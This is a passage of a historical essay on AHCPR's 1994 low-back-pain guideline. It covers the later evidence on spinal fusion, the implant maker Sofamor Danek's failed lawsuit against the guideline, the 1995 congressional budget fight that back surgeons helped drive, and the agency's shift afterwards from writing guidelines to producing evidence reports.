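The case for operating on herniated discs has held up fairly well. James Weinstein, an orthopedic surgeon who had sat on the 1994 panel, later led a large American study with both Deyo and Herkowitz among his colleagues. In its randomized part, about half of the patients assigned to surgery had it within three months, as did 30 percent of those assigned to other care. With so much switching, the comparison showed only small differences. Weinstein, Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Surgical vs Nonoperative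 Treatment for Lumbar Disk Herniation*, followed patients who had chosen their own treatment. Both groups improved, and those who chose surgery improved more, though the groups may have differed to begin with. These operations remove disc material and usually don't involve fusion.

The surgeons' case is also strong for conditions that the 1992 review excluded. The neurosurgeons' letter to Washington State listed spinal deformities such as scoliosis, some congenital conditions, local infections and the last stages of inflammatory disease. The 1994 panel had also exempted fractures, tumors and infections from its advice against early fusion.

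Degenerative spondylolisthesis with stenosis was the one common condition for which fusion had looked promising in both the review and the guideline. *Evidence-Based Recommendations for Spine Surgery* describes how the evidence had since become mixed. Some comparisons favored laminectomy plus fusion, while other studies reported excellent long-term results from relieving the pressure alone. Three randomized trials then tested whether adding fusion helped. An American trial of 66 patients, published in 2016, found a modest advantage in physical health for those who also had fusion. A Swedish trial of 247 patients, published the same year, found no advantage. In 2021, a Norwegian trial of 267 patients found that surgery without fusion was about as good, with 71 percent of those patients improving substantially, compared with 73 percent of those who also had fusion.

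The 44 percent success rate without fusion in Herkowitz and Kurz's study now looks unusually low. The panel relied on that weak trial and was too favorable to fusion on this point, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that it was prejudiced against the operation.

A 2025 meta-analysis, *Comparing fusion and complication rates after instrumented versus uninstrumented fusion for lumbar spondylolisthesis*, pooled four randomized trials of fusion with and without implants. The bones joined in 136 of 150 patients with implants and in 66 of 136 without them. The analysis estimated that a conclusive answer would take 827 patients, nearly three times as many as the trials had enrolled. Solid bone also matters only if it helps the patient. Polly recounts that in an earlier study by Herkowitz, implants produced more solid fusions but no better clinical results at two years, although by five years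 patients whose bones had joined were doing better than those whose bones had not.

### What happened to practice

Most of the guideline's advice on everyday care lasted longer than Deyo's remark about obsolescence suggests. The Royal College of General Practitioners in Britain compared that advice with reviews published since 1994. Its *Acute Low Back Pain* reports no change on manipulation and a stronger case against bed rest.

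American doctors seem to have changed their habits only a little. Jackson and Browning, in *Impact of National Low Back Pain Guidelines on Clinical Practice*, compared primary care visits by adults aged 20 to 55 in the three years before the guideline's release year with those in the three years after it. Prescriptions of muscle relaxants fell from 29 to 20 percent of visits, as the panel would have wished, but X-ray orders rose slightly, from 15.4 to 19.4 percent.

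In 2009 Deyo, Mirza and colleagues reported that the rate of spinal fusion surgery had risen 220 percent from 1990 to 2001. *Spinal Fusion for Chronic Low Back Pain* gives an increase of 336 percent for 1996 to 2001 alone, which is hard to reconcile with the smaller rise over the longer period. Growth was fastest after 1996, when regulators approved a new type of implant, a metal cage that fits between the vertebrae.

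Lumbar fusions kept increasing after the first randomized trials. Deyo's collaborator Brook Martin and his colleagues counted about 123,000 elective lumbar fusions in American hospitals in 2004 and 199,000 in 2015. Spondylolisthesis and scoliosis accounted for much of the growth, and an aging population would have produced some of it anyway. But about 42 percent of the 2015 operations were for worn discs, herniated discs or stenosis, where the evidence for adding a fusion was weakest.

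NASS now publishes its own recommendations on what insurers should cover. Its committees start with systematic reviews and randomized trials, and where those are lacking, NASS relies on the experience of its members.

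## Why did a maker of spinal implants lose its lawsuit against the guideline?

Sofamor Danek, a Memphis company that made screws and rods for spinal fusion, sued in May 1994 to stop AHCPR from publishing its back-pain guideline. The company argued that the panel writing the guideline had worked largely in private, which federal law forbids groups that advise the government to do. Two courts ruled against the company because the panel's job was to advise doctors and patients rather than the government. But the company could show that Congress had wanted the guidelines to serve Medicare, which was much of the reason Congress found AHCPR appealing.

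### The company and its screws

The pedicles are two short columns of bone that join the front of a vertebra to the arch at the back. In a fusion with pedicle screws, the surgeon drives screws through the pedicles of neighboring vertebrae and connects them with rods or plates. The metal holds the vertebrae still while the graft grows between them. Sofamor Danek's *Prospectus* (1998) reported about 500,000 fusions worldwide in 1997, some 40 percent of them with implants.

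The company had about half of the world market for spinal implants that year. Implants and a line of bone dowels brought in 83 percent of its $312.9 million in revenue. It told investors that it believed more than 90 percent of fusions with implants succeeded, while AHCPR's reviewers had found satisfactory results in 71 percent. The company may have been counting solid bone rather than pain relief, so the two figures may not be comparable.

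American sales of spinal implants passed $200 million in 1995, according to Citeline's *Spinal Concepts Inc*. If Sofamor Danek also had half of that market, a 10 percent drop in implant operations would have cost it about $10 million a year. The guideline alone was unlikely to cause such a drop, because it advised against fusion only in the first three months of pain, when surgeons seldom operate. The company would have lost that much only if doctors or insurers applied the advice to chronic pain too.

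The company was also being sued over the screws themselves. Plaintiffs' lawyers used a letter in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) called such devices "investigational" and said they needed approval before sale, according to RRY Publications, which covers orthopedics. Steven Phillips, the company's lead counsel, said the letter gave plaintiffs a "simple and alluring explanation" of why some patients' screws had broken. Clinica's *Sofamor to take $50 million charge for legal costs* reports that the company eventually set aside $50 million for about 2,800 lawsuits. A federal publication that found no good evidence for fusion might have helped those plaintiffs, though the harm the company described in court was lost sales.

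### The chances it had to speak to the panel

*Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*, by the government's lawyers Days, Hunger and colleagues, lists several opportunities that Sofamor Danek passed up. AHCPR publicly asked for nominations to the panel in March 1991, and the company did not respond. In September 1992 the panel held a public meeting with 21 speakers, including representatives of orthopedic surgeons, chiropractors and the insurer Liberty Mutual. The company sent neither a speaker nor a document. In November 1993 its lawyers wrote to AHCPR to say that the panel was subject to the law on advisory committees. AHCPR disagreed but offered to consider the company as a technical witness, and the company ignored the offer.

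The company could not have expected a seat on the panel, because AHCPR excluded anyone whose financial interests might seriously compromise the work. But it could have sent in studies, as it later did for FDA. In October 1995, FDA's *Orthopedic Devices* proposed putting certain pedicle screw systems in class II, which would spare them the strictest form of review before sale. The company wanted that classification and responded with 301 pages of comments in two installments, according to The Gray Sheet's *In Brief*.

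The FDA's decision would directly affect how the company could sell its screws, while the panel could only advise. The company may also have thought in 1992 that a panel on short-term back pain had little to do with its products. The missed opportunities make it harder to believe that the company mainly wanted to be heard, though neither court based its ruling on them.

### What the law on advisory committees requires

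Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 to cut the number and cost of the government's many advisory groups, and to let the public see what they were telling officials. A committee covered by the Act must:

- file a charter that states its objectives and the scope of its work
- announce its meetings in advance and open them to the public
- keep detailed minutes and let the public see its records, with some exceptions
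- have members who represent a fair balance of views
- be free of improper influence from special interests and from the officials who appoint it

Suppose the Environmental Protection Agency appoints ten scientists to recommend a limit on a chemical in drinking water. A company that makes the chemical may attend their meetings, read their minutes, and object if all ten come from groups that want the chemical banned.

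The Act covers a group if Congress, the president or an agency "established or utilized" it "in the interest of obtaining advice or recommendations" for the president or a federal agency. AHCPR did not dispute that it had set up the back-pain panel or that the panel had not followed the rules on public access. The case therefore depended on whether the panel existed to advise the federal government.

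According to the trial judge in *Sofamor Danek Group, Inc. v. Clinton* (Kessler, 1994), the company wanted an order barring the government from publishing the guideline, distributing it or relying on it in any way. This was a drastic remedy for closed meetings, because the panel had already finished its work and the order would have kept the results from doctors and patients without opening the panel's discussions.

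### The two rulings

Kessler ruled for the government on December 6, 1994, two days before AHCPR planned to release the guideline. She had read a confidential draft and found no advice to any federal agency in its 182 pages. The 1989 act described guidelines as aids for "physicians, educators, and health care practitioners", and the draft matched that description. (The Clinton in the case's name is J. Jarrett Clinton, AHCPR's administrator when the suit began, not the president.)

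She accepted that Medicare officials might later use the guideline to decide what to pay for. But in her view, whether the Act applied depended on whom a group was meant to advise, not on who eventually read the advice. Otherwise any textbook or study that an official relied on could turn its authors into a federal advisory committee. She contrasted the panel with a group of scientists that the Interior Department had asked for advice on whether to list the Alabama sturgeon as an endangered species. Another court had applied the Act to that group because its advice went to the department.

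One precedent Kessler cited fit her argument poorly, though her main argument did not depend on it. In that case, a judge had exempted scientists who advised the energy secretary on a nuclear reactor's safety, because their question was narrow and technical. Those scientists were plainly advising the government, so by Kessler's own test the Act should have covered them.

She also had practical reasons for refusing to block publication. She called the company's fear of losing sales "speculative and remote" and weighed it against the public's interest in a guide to a problem that affects 15 to 20 percent of Americans each year. She was probably right that nobody could predict lost sales from the guideline's text, and fusion became much more common in the years that followed.

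The D.C. Circuit affirmed her decision on August 4, 1995. By then the company mainly argued that the panel had two purposes, one of which was to advise HCFA on what Medicare should pay for. The judges replied that the law stated only one purpose, improving care by helping clinicians. They called the panel "operational" because its task was to develop guidelines for practitioners, not to advise the government. Congress had also given federal officials no say over the substance of the guidelines, so they didn't need advice about it.

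They found further support elsewhere in the 1989 act. In the same section of the law, Congress had created an advisory council for AHCPR and written that the council "shall advise" the health secretary. It had used no such words for the guideline panels, which suggested that the omission was deliberate.

Sofamor Danek warned that this reasoning would let agencies escape the Act by giving every committee another official purpose. The judges answered that they were relying on a purpose stated by Congress, which can exempt any committee it likes and so has no reason to disguise a committee's purpose. An agency has no such power, so courts might be more suspicious of how it describes its own committee.

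The government also relied on a 1989 Supreme Court decision that the Act did not cover an American Bar Association committee just because the Justice Department consulted it about possible judges. Days and colleagues argued that the same was true of the back-pain panel. The comparison is weaker than they suggested, because the bar association was a private body that chose its own committee, whereas AHCPR had appointed the panel and paid for its work. The D.C. Circuit took this difference into account. It added that nothing in the record showed that HCFA or any other agency intended to use the guideline to make policy when AHCPR appointed the panel.

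The company asked the Supreme Court to hear the case on October 30, 1995. It conceded that no other appeals court had disagreed with the ruling, and such disagreement is one of the main reasons the justices take a case. They declined on February 20, 1996, according to the Supreme Court's *October Term 1995 Reference Index*. Their refusal left the lower court's decision in place without endorsing its reasoning.

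### Did Congress want the panels to advise Medicare?

The company's best evidence came from the 1989 act. Congress had required AHCPR to consult HCFA about which conditions to choose and told the health secretary to make sure the choices reflected Medicare's needs. The first three guidelines were to cover conditions that cost Medicare a lot and that doctors treated in very different ways, or that otherwise met the program's needs.

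The D.C. Circuit answered that this advice went the other way, since HCFA was telling AHCPR what to study. That answer is good but limited. If an insurer pays a publisher for a first-aid manual on the injuries that cost it most, the manual is still written for people who give first aid. The judges added that Medicare could save money simply because doctors who followed a guideline treated patients more efficiently.

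Other parts of the record don't fit this explanation as well. The negotiators who settled the final text of the 1989 act wrote in their report that they wanted the guidelines "reflected" in Medicare's payment determinations. The judges put this passage in a footnote and accepted that Congress might have intended HCFA to consult the guidelines. The government wrote in its own brief that Congress "no doubt intended" federal agencies to take account of them. If Congress planned this use from the start, HCFA's use of the guideline was not accidental. Still, a committee report is not law, and the wording of the act itself supported the government's position.

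The act did require the health secretary to use the first set of guidelines in Medicare. According to the text reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *Research on Outcomes of Health Care Services and Procedures*, Congress set aside $4 million of Medicare's money over three years for this and for measuring the effects on quality and cost. Anyone who challenged one of those guidelines would have had a better case than Sofamor Danek, because Medicare had to use them.

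The back-pain guideline came too late to be one of them. It is fourteenth in the list that Jaggar gave to Congress, and the D.C. Circuit was correct that nothing in the law required HCFA to consider it. The panel's decision at its first meeting, in November 1991, to study adults aged 18 to 65 also counts against the company's theory. A panel set up to advise Medicare would hardly have left out most of Medicare's patients. The government mentioned this decision in its brief but did not base an argument on it.

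The courts therefore ruled correctly on this guideline, although the distinction between advising doctors and advising Medicare was less clear than the judges suggested.

### A clinical guide that was also supposed to save money

The government's defense was awkward for AHCPR because lawmakers valued the guidelines partly as a way to control costs. When AHCPR released the back-pain guideline two days after Kessler's ruling, its administrator was already talking about how much money the guideline might save.

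On July 25, 1995, ten days before the appeals ruling, Jaggar testified to the House subcommittee responsible for Medicare. She said that widespread use of guidelines could ideally "eliminate waste, and avoid unnecessary procedures". Her examples included a peer review organization that had taught doctors and patients at five hospitals about AHCPR's advice on enlarged prostates. Prostate surgery there had fallen by 75 percent, according to preliminary data, and the savings exceeded $1.3 million. HCFA hired peer review organizations to look for unnecessary care given to Medicare patients, so guidelines could affect the program's spending without a new coverage decision.

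Users had also complained that the guidelines seldom compared the costs of treatments, and AHCPR planned to add cost comparisons. These would have made future guidelines more useful to insurers and made it harder to persuade surgeons that the guidelines had nothing to do with payment.

Both descriptions of the guidelines could be true. If doctors read one and ordered 100,000 fewer useless scans for Medicare patients, at $500 each (the figures are invented), Medicare would save $50 million even though nobody had advised HCFA and no payment rule had changed. But the distinction that decided the lawsuit meant little to an implant maker, which loses the same sale whether a surgeon follows the guideline or Medicare refuses to pay.

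The defense also drew attention to how little control AHCPR had over the text. Days and colleagues argued that the panel was "operational" because no official could alter its work, whereas an agency may change or reject an advisory committee's suggestions. They also pointed to a notice in the guideline saying that publication did not necessarily mean the health department endorsed it. Yet AHCPR was sending out free copies, and surgeons who disagreed with the panel could reasonably ask which official to complain to.

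AHCPR could have voluntarily opened more of the panel's meetings. Jaggar found that users already considered its process more open and less biased than those of private organizations, few of which included patients. If the meetings had been public, companies could have lobbied individual members, and some members might have spoken less freely. But minutes of the discussions on surgery would have let critics check the charge of prejudice. Because AHCPR won in court, it did not have to provide them, and the back surgeons who were by then campaigning against it in Congress could go on objecting to the secrecy.

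## How did back surgeons' complaints turn into a House move to end the agency?

Neil Kahanovitz, a back surgeon from Arlington, Virginia, took the complaints about AHCPR to House Republicans who were already looking for agencies to abolish. Their party had won control of Congress in November 1994 on a promise to balance the budget, and it associated AHCPR with President Clinton's failed health plan. On August 3, 1995, the House agreed to cut the agency's budget roughly in half. But House leaders had already promised to accept a higher Senate figure, and AHCPR lost about a fifth of its budget.

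### The surgeons' campaign

The New Republic later described the whole affair as an attempt by NASS to discredit the agency, but the history it reprinted, by Gray and colleagues, describes two separate efforts that used similar arguments in different places.

NASS made its case in its 1994 letter to the journal *Spine*. The letter's complaints about methods and payers were ordinary ones for a medical society, and AHCPR's researchers could answer them in print. Only the charge that taxpayers' money had been wasted was better suited to Congress.

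Kahanovitz took that argument to Congress. He formed a lobbying group, the Center for Patient Advocacy, which organized a letter-writing campaign. Despite its name, the group was founded by a surgeon to fight over research on surgery. *Newtered*, Brownlee's article about the agency's decline, reports that many surgeons wrote to Congress to say that the guideline panel was biased, and that the group lobbied against the entire agency. Most of AHCPR's budget paid for work unrelated to backs.

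Kahanovitz also had a patient who worked for Henry Bonilla, a Texas Republican on the House subcommittee that wrote AHCPR's budget. He won over Bonilla and three other Republicans: Sam Johnson and Joe Barton of Texas, and Gerald Solomon of New York, who chaired the committee that decides which amendments may reach the House floor. Bonilla, Johnson and Solomon then led the effort to end the agency's funding.

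In the trade press, however, Managed Care (1999) and Dynamic Chiropractic's *AHCPR Undergoes Reconstructive Surgery* both blamed the campaign on a group of Texas spine surgeons, and California Healthline's *AHCPR* repeated the story with the qualifier "some say". Texas surgeons may well have written to their representatives, but the organizer practiced in Virginia. The story may have shifted to Texas because three of his four main allies in the House came from there.

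### Why the new majority was ready to listen

The House Budget Committee put AHCPR on a list of 140 federal programs to eliminate. Its stated reason, in a passage quoted by Ginieczki, was that AHCPR had "performed an advocacy role in the health care debate" for two years while its funding grew from $125 million to $163 million. The committee did not give back surgery as its reason.

The complaint referred to Clinton's attempt to reform health insurance, which collapsed in 1994. The president's task force had repeatedly asked AHCPR to analyze data on proposals under consideration, and the agency became the administration's adviser on what those proposals would cost. This work made the agency better known in Washington, and its supporters could cite it as proof that health services research was useful to people other than researchers.

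Federal agencies normally estimate the cost of a president's plans, whichever president is in office, and that work is different from campaigning for the plans. But AHCPR had done its most prominent work for one side of a bitter dispute, and the other side now controlled its budget. The committee's figures also made the agency's growth look like a reward for its help. Some of that growth may have been unrelated to Clinton, because Congress settled the fiscal 1993 budget before he took office.

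The new Speaker, Newt Gingrich, had unusually tight control over Republicans on the Appropriations Committee. He required them to sign a letter promising to follow the leadership's plan for budget cuts. A former member of the subcommittee told Ginieczki that the Speaker had to approve each of its funding decisions before a bill went to the floor. An agency with supporters on the subcommittee could no longer assume they would be free to protect it.

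In early 1995, AHCPR's administrator, Clifton Gaus, asked the subcommittee for a 19 percent increase, which would have raised the agency's budget to roughly $190 million. Bonilla replied that the national debt was growing by almost $10,000 a second. He then said that "very good, reputable" orthopedic surgeons had told him the back-pain study was biased against them, and that whether or not they were right, a perception that strong "may as well be real".

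Under that standard, the people hurt by a finding could always defeat it by complaining loudly enough to create a perception of bias. The subcommittee's chairman, John Porter of Illinois, was more sympathetic and generally thought the back-pain guideline credible, but even he asked Gaus why the government needed to produce guidelines at all.

Neutral sources gave Porter's question some support. The General Accounting Office, the Office of Technology Assessment and the Physician Payment Review Commission, which advised Congress on Medicare's fees, had all criticized the guideline program's effectiveness. Bonilla cited the commission's finding that the guidelines had little effect on practice and that private organizations seldom used them.

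This was a reasonable criticism of the program, but it fit poorly with the surgeons' complaint. If hardly anyone followed the guidelines, the one on back pain posed little threat to surgery. Although the surgeons feared that AHCPR would change what doctors did and Bonilla grouped it with "do-nothing agencies", both could still vote or lobby for the same budget cut.

### The fiscal 1996 budget, stage by stage

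The sum proposed for AHCPR changed several times in a little over a year.

| Stage | Amount for AHCPR |
|---|---|
| Fiscal 1995 budget | $159 million to $163 million, depending on the account |
| AHCPR's request for fiscal 1996 | About $190 million |
| House budget plan, spring 1995 | Nothing |
| House Appropriations Committee, July 1995 | $125.5 million |
| Johnson's original amendment, which he replaced before the vote | Nothing |
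| House floor, August 3, 1995 | About $65 million |
| Senate recommendation | About $125 million |
| Final law, April 1996 | $125.3 million |

The first threat was the budget resolution, which Congress can adopt each year to set spending totals and list the assumptions behind them. Around the end of June, the headline of Pharma Intelligence's *FDA's FY 1996 spending bill passes unamended by House panel* reported that the resolution assumed AHCPR's elimination. But a budget resolution is not a law, and the appropriations committees can find the required savings elsewhere.

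Porter's subcommittee cut AHCPR's funding but did not abolish the agency. The House Appropriations Committee sent the bill to the floor on July 27 with *House Report 104-209* (1995). On August 2, Porter told the House that the bill would end 170 programs and cut AHCPR by 21 percent, to $125.5 million (Congressional Record, 1995). AHCPR had therefore already escaped abolition once in committee, a week before the floor debate that most accounts concentrate on.

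The cut to AHCPR was still severe, since the bill reduced the spending it covered by 9 percent overall and the health department's share by only 3.5 percent. NIH received 5.7 percent more, so hostility to medical research in general does not explain AHCPR's cut. Other agencies whose findings or rulings annoyed businesses took larger percentage cuts than AHCPR. The institute that studies workplace injuries lost 25 percent, and the board that rules on disputes between unions and employers lost 30 percent.

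### What did the House vote for on August 3?

The Congressional Record for August 3 shows that the House never voted on Johnson's plan to eliminate AHCPR's funding. Johnson explained that he had first proposed to end all of the agency's funding and put the savings toward the deficit, but had since replaced that plan with a compromise. The compromise cut $60 million and barred the agency from spending Medicare trust fund money. The House agreed to it shortly before midnight without a recorded vote. Brownlee is therefore wrong that the House voted to eliminate the funding, and Ginieczki is wrong that it defeated Johnson's amendment to do so.

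The summary of the day's business in the Congressional Record (1995) may have added to the confusion. It lists the Johnson amendment among those the House accepted, but describes it only as an increase in education spending and doesn't mention its effect on AHCPR.

The education money helps explain why the compromise was easy to accept. The amendment took $60 million from AHCPR and gave $150 million to schools and vocational training. This was possible because Congress limits both how much agencies may commit and how much cash they pay out in a given year. Randy Cunningham, a California Republican, said in a statement printed with the debate that AHCPR would have paid out $18 million of its $60 million in the first year. The education programs spent more slowly, so they would pay out the same amount from their $150 million. The exchange therefore added nothing to cash spending that year,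 although it committed the government to spending $90 million more in total.

So the amendment no longer did what Johnson had wanted, but he still urged members to support it to "help lower the deficit". For lawmakers who cared little about AHCPR, it offered $150 million for popular programs at the expense of an agency few voters had heard of.

Johnson argued that the agency wasted money. He cited its 270 employees and the $778 million it had spent in six years, and called it the "Agency for High Cost Publications and Research". He mocked a study that found cardiologists knew more than primary care doctors about new heart attack treatments. The finding matters, even if it sounds obvious, because primary care doctors also treat people with heart disease, and those patients may die if their doctor has not heard of an effective drug.

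He also warned that within seven years AHCPR would have "stolen" $80 million from older Americans through the Medicare trust funds. His own figures add up to $70 million, with $29.4 million already received from the funds and $5.8 million a year for the next seven years. At the time, his party was planning to reduce Medicare spending by $270 billion.

Bonilla wrote in his statement that AHCPR had spent more than $775 million and released 15 guidelines, while private organizations had published 1,800. Those figures imply a cost of more than $50 million per guideline, but the $775 million was the agency's total spending, which also covered research and other work. The guideline program cost only about $6 million in 1995. If it never cost more than that in a year, the 15 guidelines cost at most about $2.4 million each.

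His Texas example was a better argument. A committee of doctors, insurers and members of the public in Texas had written guidelines for treating injured workers, donating their time and paying their own expenses. Volunteers can clearly write guidelines cheaply. But the back-pain panel's staff reviewed thousands of articles, which volunteers cannot easily do for free. The people most willing to volunteer may also be those with a financial interest in the answer.

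### Who rescued the agency?

The deal that did the most to save AHCPR was made before the amendment reached the House floor. According to Gray and colleagues, as Ginieczki recounts, three House members made it with Bob Livingston, the Republican chairman of the Appropriations Committee: Porter; David Obey of Wisconsin, the committee's senior Democrat; and Bill Thomas, a California Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on Medicare. Under the deal, Republican leaders would support the Senate's figure for AHCPR when the two chambers negotiated the final bill, so the House's $60 million cut was unlikely to become law.

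On the floor, Obey accepted the amendment "for the moment", because it helped vocational education, and said negotiators would have to repair the damage later. If Gray and colleagues are right about the deal, he already had the leadership's promise when he said this, though his listeners could have taken it for a losing side's hope. But Johnson told the House that the cut was a first step and that Republicans could fight for total elimination the following year.

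Obey argued that Congress could not safely cut Medicare without AHCPR. The Republicans had said they could save $270 billion without hurting older patients. To do that, Obey argued, they had to know which care was wasteful, and AHCPR's outcomes research was supposed to identify it. He said that Thomas and Bill Archer, the Texas Republican who chaired Thomas's parent committee, agreed with him about the amendment. Both men were responsible for finding savings in Medicare, so they had a practical use for the agency. Archer's position also shows that the Texas delegation was not united behind the surgeons.

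This was nearly the same prospect that had alarmed the surgeons and turned them against the agency, but it won the agency support among the lawmakers who managed Medicare. HCFA's need for advice had similarly saved some of the Center's work after 1981.

The bill passed the House by 219 votes to 208 but stalled in the Senate. Livingston said in the Congressional Record (1996) that a filibuster, in which senators prolong debate to prevent a vote, had blocked it. In March 1996 he brought forward a single measure to cover this bill and three others that Clinton had vetoed. On April 30, almost seven months into the fiscal year, AHCPR (1996) announced that Congress had given it $125.3 million. This was the Senate's figure, as Livingston had promised, and almost exactly what Porter's subcommittee had proposed the previous July.

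Brownlee credits the rescue to a handful of Republican supporters in the Senate. Under the House leaders' promise, the agency's funding depended on the Senate's recommendation, so the deal would not have protected the agency if the Senate had also proposed $65 million. But Brownlee leaves out the House members who had made the Senate's figure decisive.

Outside groups supported AHCPR more visibly in the next budget round. On June 13, 1996, Porter's subcommittee cut $19 million from the $125 million he had proposed for fiscal 1997, then restored it the same evening. In AHCPR's *Media Advisory Regarding FY97 Funding* (1996), Gaus attributed the reversal to a "strong show of broad-based support from the health care industry". The agency had an interest in describing its support as broad, but the quick reversal is consistent with his account. Nobody had mounted a comparable defense of the Center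 in 1981. By June 1996, however, AHCPR had announced that it would stop writing guidelines, so its new defenders were not necessarily defending the guidelines that had caused the trouble.

### Was the final cut 21 or 25 percent?

Ginieczki reports a 21 percent cut to AHCPR's total budget and a 25 percent cut that the agency then made to its existing research grants and contracts. Brownlee puts the fiscal 1995 budget at $159 million, and $125.3 million is 21 percent less than that. Jaggar's testimony had put the 1995 budget at $163 million, which would make the reduction 23 percent.

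Grants would fall by a larger percentage than the total budget if other costs, such as salaries, could not be reduced as quickly. The budget fell by $33.7 million from $159 million, and $33.7 million is 25 percent of about $135 million. The two percentages would therefore be consistent if about $24 million had not been cut, though Ginieczki does not say how the agency arrived at its figure.

Managed Care and Dynamic Chiropractic both reported that Congress had cut the budget in half. The House agreed to that cut on August 3, but it never became law. The 25 percent cut was the one that mattered to researchers who already had grants, because they had planned their studies and hired staff expecting the money to continue.

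### How much did the surgeons cause?

In 1997, Deyo, who had led the back-pain PORT, and four colleagues described the campaign in the *New England Journal of Medicine* as an example of intimidation by special-interest groups. Their article, *The Messenger under Attack*, compared it with attacks on researchers who had questioned the safety of some blood pressure drugs, and on others who had studied people who believed that everyday chemicals made them ill. In each case, people with a stake in the findings had gone beyond disputing the evidence and had tried to discredit the researchers or their sponsors.

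The other two disputes did not depend on a new majority in Congress, so the comparison shows that researchers can come under this kind of pressure whoever is in power. But Deyo and some of his coauthors had been targets themselves, so they were not neutral judges of their critics' motives.

A surgeon could also reasonably object to the word "intimidation". Americans have a constitutional right to petition their government, and Congress may properly question how a federal agency spends public money. Kahanovitz did nothing unusual when he wrote to lawmakers and encouraged others to do so. The objection is a weaker defense of the campaign's goal. If a group tries to close a whole agency because it dislikes one finding, researchers on other subjects will notice, and some may choose safer topics.

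Ginieczki, like Gray and colleagues, puts more weight on partisan politics, and an earlier dispute supports their view. In 1993 three organizations of eye surgeons and specialists attacked a large study by AHCPR's cataract PORT. They had as much reason as the back surgeons to worry about their incomes, but they never attacked the agency itself. The dispute ended when eye doctors found that the PORT's data helped them. They used the data to discredit a federal report of widespread inappropriate cataract surgery, and to make a consulting firm withdraw a guideline that some insurers had relied on to refuse payment.

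The two disputes differed, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the 1994 election. The eye doctors had no one like Kahanovitz, and the back-pain research offered surgeons much less that they could use. But Democrats controlled Congress in 1993, so a campaign to abolish the agency would have had little chance. By 1995 the Budget Committee wanted to close AHCPR for its own reasons.

The floor debate also points toward budget politics. Those who spoke or submitted statements on Johnson's amendment talked about the deficit, duplication, Medicare's finances and education, and none of them mentioned back surgery. Bonilla came closest when he referred to the "motives and biases" of some researchers. He said he had been questioning the agency for more than three years, which would mean he started well before the guideline appeared and before Kahanovitz's group began its campaign.

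Lawmakers do not always give their real reasons in a debate, and an attack on waste sounds better than a favor to surgeons. The three men who led the effort had all heard from Kahanovitz. The bill ended 170 programs and they could have picked many other small agencies, but members of Congress were willing to offer amendments against only a few by name. The surgeons very probably helped make AHCPR one of those few.

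The surgeons' effect on the agency's budget is harder to see. The floor amendment was the part of the budget fight most closely tied to Kahanovitz's allies, and the final law reversed its $60 million cut. Porter's subcommittee, which was under orders to save money, made the 21 percent reduction, and it cut some other agencies more deeply. Bonilla sat on the subcommittee and may have pushed it to cut AHCPR more than it otherwise would have. But even without the surgeons' complaints, the Republican House would probably have cut a substantial sum from an agency it associated with the Clinton health plan.

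The surgeons had more influence over which part of AHCPR came under attack. The Budget Committee had objected to its work on health reform, which was already over. At the hearing, Bonilla and others focused on the guidelines, particularly the one on back pain, so the agency's leaders had a fairly clear idea of what they could give up to make peace with the subcommittee.

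## What did the agency give up after 1995, and did that make it safer?

AHCPR stopped writing clinical practice guidelines in 1996 and left recommendations to medical societies, insurers and Medicare. Its quarrel with doctors died down, and by 2009 its yearly budget had roughly tripled. But House appropriators proposed closing it four more times between 2012 and 2024. In 2025 and 2026 the Trump administration shut down most of its grant program without the consent of Congress, which had kept funding it. Giving up guidelines probably placated the surgeons, but it didn't protect the agency from opponents who wanted it gone for other reasons.

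### What replaced the guidelines

By June 1996, AHCPR had announced that it would sponsor no new guidelines, and the nineteenth and last came out that November. Ending such a small program saved little money, but it meant that doctors would no longer receive advice for or against an operation in a booklet with the agency's name on it.

In 1997 the agency hired 12 outside research groups, at places such as Duke, Johns Hopkins and RAND, and called them Evidence-based Practice Centers. A medical society, an insurer or a federal office proposes a question, and the agency assigns it to one of the centers. The center's staff search for studies, grade them and combine the results, much as the back-pain panel's staff had done, and publish a report. The report normally contains no advice on what doctors should do, but whoever proposed the question can use it to write a guideline or a payment rule.

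Suppose a center reports that an operation relieves pain slightly better than exercise but causes more complications. A surgeons' society might advise its members to offer the operation when exercise has failed. An insurer might pay for it only after a year of exercise. Both can cite the same report, and a surgeon who objects to the insurer's rule will complain to the insurer.

Under this arrangement, the agency lost much of its direct influence on practice. A family doctor in 1995 could get a free federal booklet on how to treat a sore back, whereas the new reports were long technical documents for people who write guidelines, and they changed care only if somebody else acted on them. The loss may have been modest, since there was only weak evidence that the old guidelines had changed doctors' habits. Patients also lost a guaranteed role, because the law had required the agency to include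 consumers on its guideline panels but did not require medical societies to include them when writing their own guidelines.

The agency also built a website, the National Guideline Clearinghouse, which opened around the end of 1998. It carried summaries of guidelines written by other organizations, and users could compare guidelines that disagreed. The agency's partners were a trade group for health insurers and the AMA, which had fought the Center's power to recommend standards. The AMA had no reason to fight a federal site that publicized medical societies' guidelines. The agency could reject guidelines that didn't meet its entry criteria, but it no longer decided what they recommended. It closed the site in July 2018, when the money for it ran out.

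### The 1999 law and the agency's role in payment

The Healthcare Research and Quality Act, which President Clinton signed in December 1999, put the retreat into law. It removed the word "policy" from the agency's name, ten years after congressional staff put it there to make research sound important. It replaced the part of the 1989 act that set up the guideline program. It also provided that the agency "shall not mandate national standards of clinical practice". AHCPR had never had the power to mandate anything, so this provision removed no authority, but it gave the agency's defenders an answer to the charge that the agency wanted to tell doctors how to practice.

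The same law required AHRQ to report every year on the quality of American health care and on disparities in care between groups, such as racial minorities and the rest of the population. These reports were more exposed to political interference than the guidelines had been, because under the 1989 rules no official could alter a guideline panel's text. In 2003 health department officials toned down the first disparities report before its release. Henry Waxman, the congressman who had tried to save the Center, publicized the changes, and the department then released the earlier version.

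AHRQ kept more of its influence over payment than over medical practice. Medicare still asked for technology assessments, and AHRQ passed the requests to the outside centers, which described the evidence and left the conclusion to Medicare. In 2006 the center at Duke assessed spinal fusion for Medicare's expert advisory committee. The subject was as sensitive for surgeons as it had been in 1994, but no campaign to close the agency followed.

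Congress limited this role as well. A 2003 law that added drug coverage to Medicare required AHRQ to compare the effectiveness of treatments, including drugs, but barred Medicare from using the results "to withhold coverage of a prescription drug". The law thus gave drug makers, before the research began, a protection that the makers of spinal implants had never had. The research could still influence doctors and private insurers.

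### Patient safety and the 2009 stimulus

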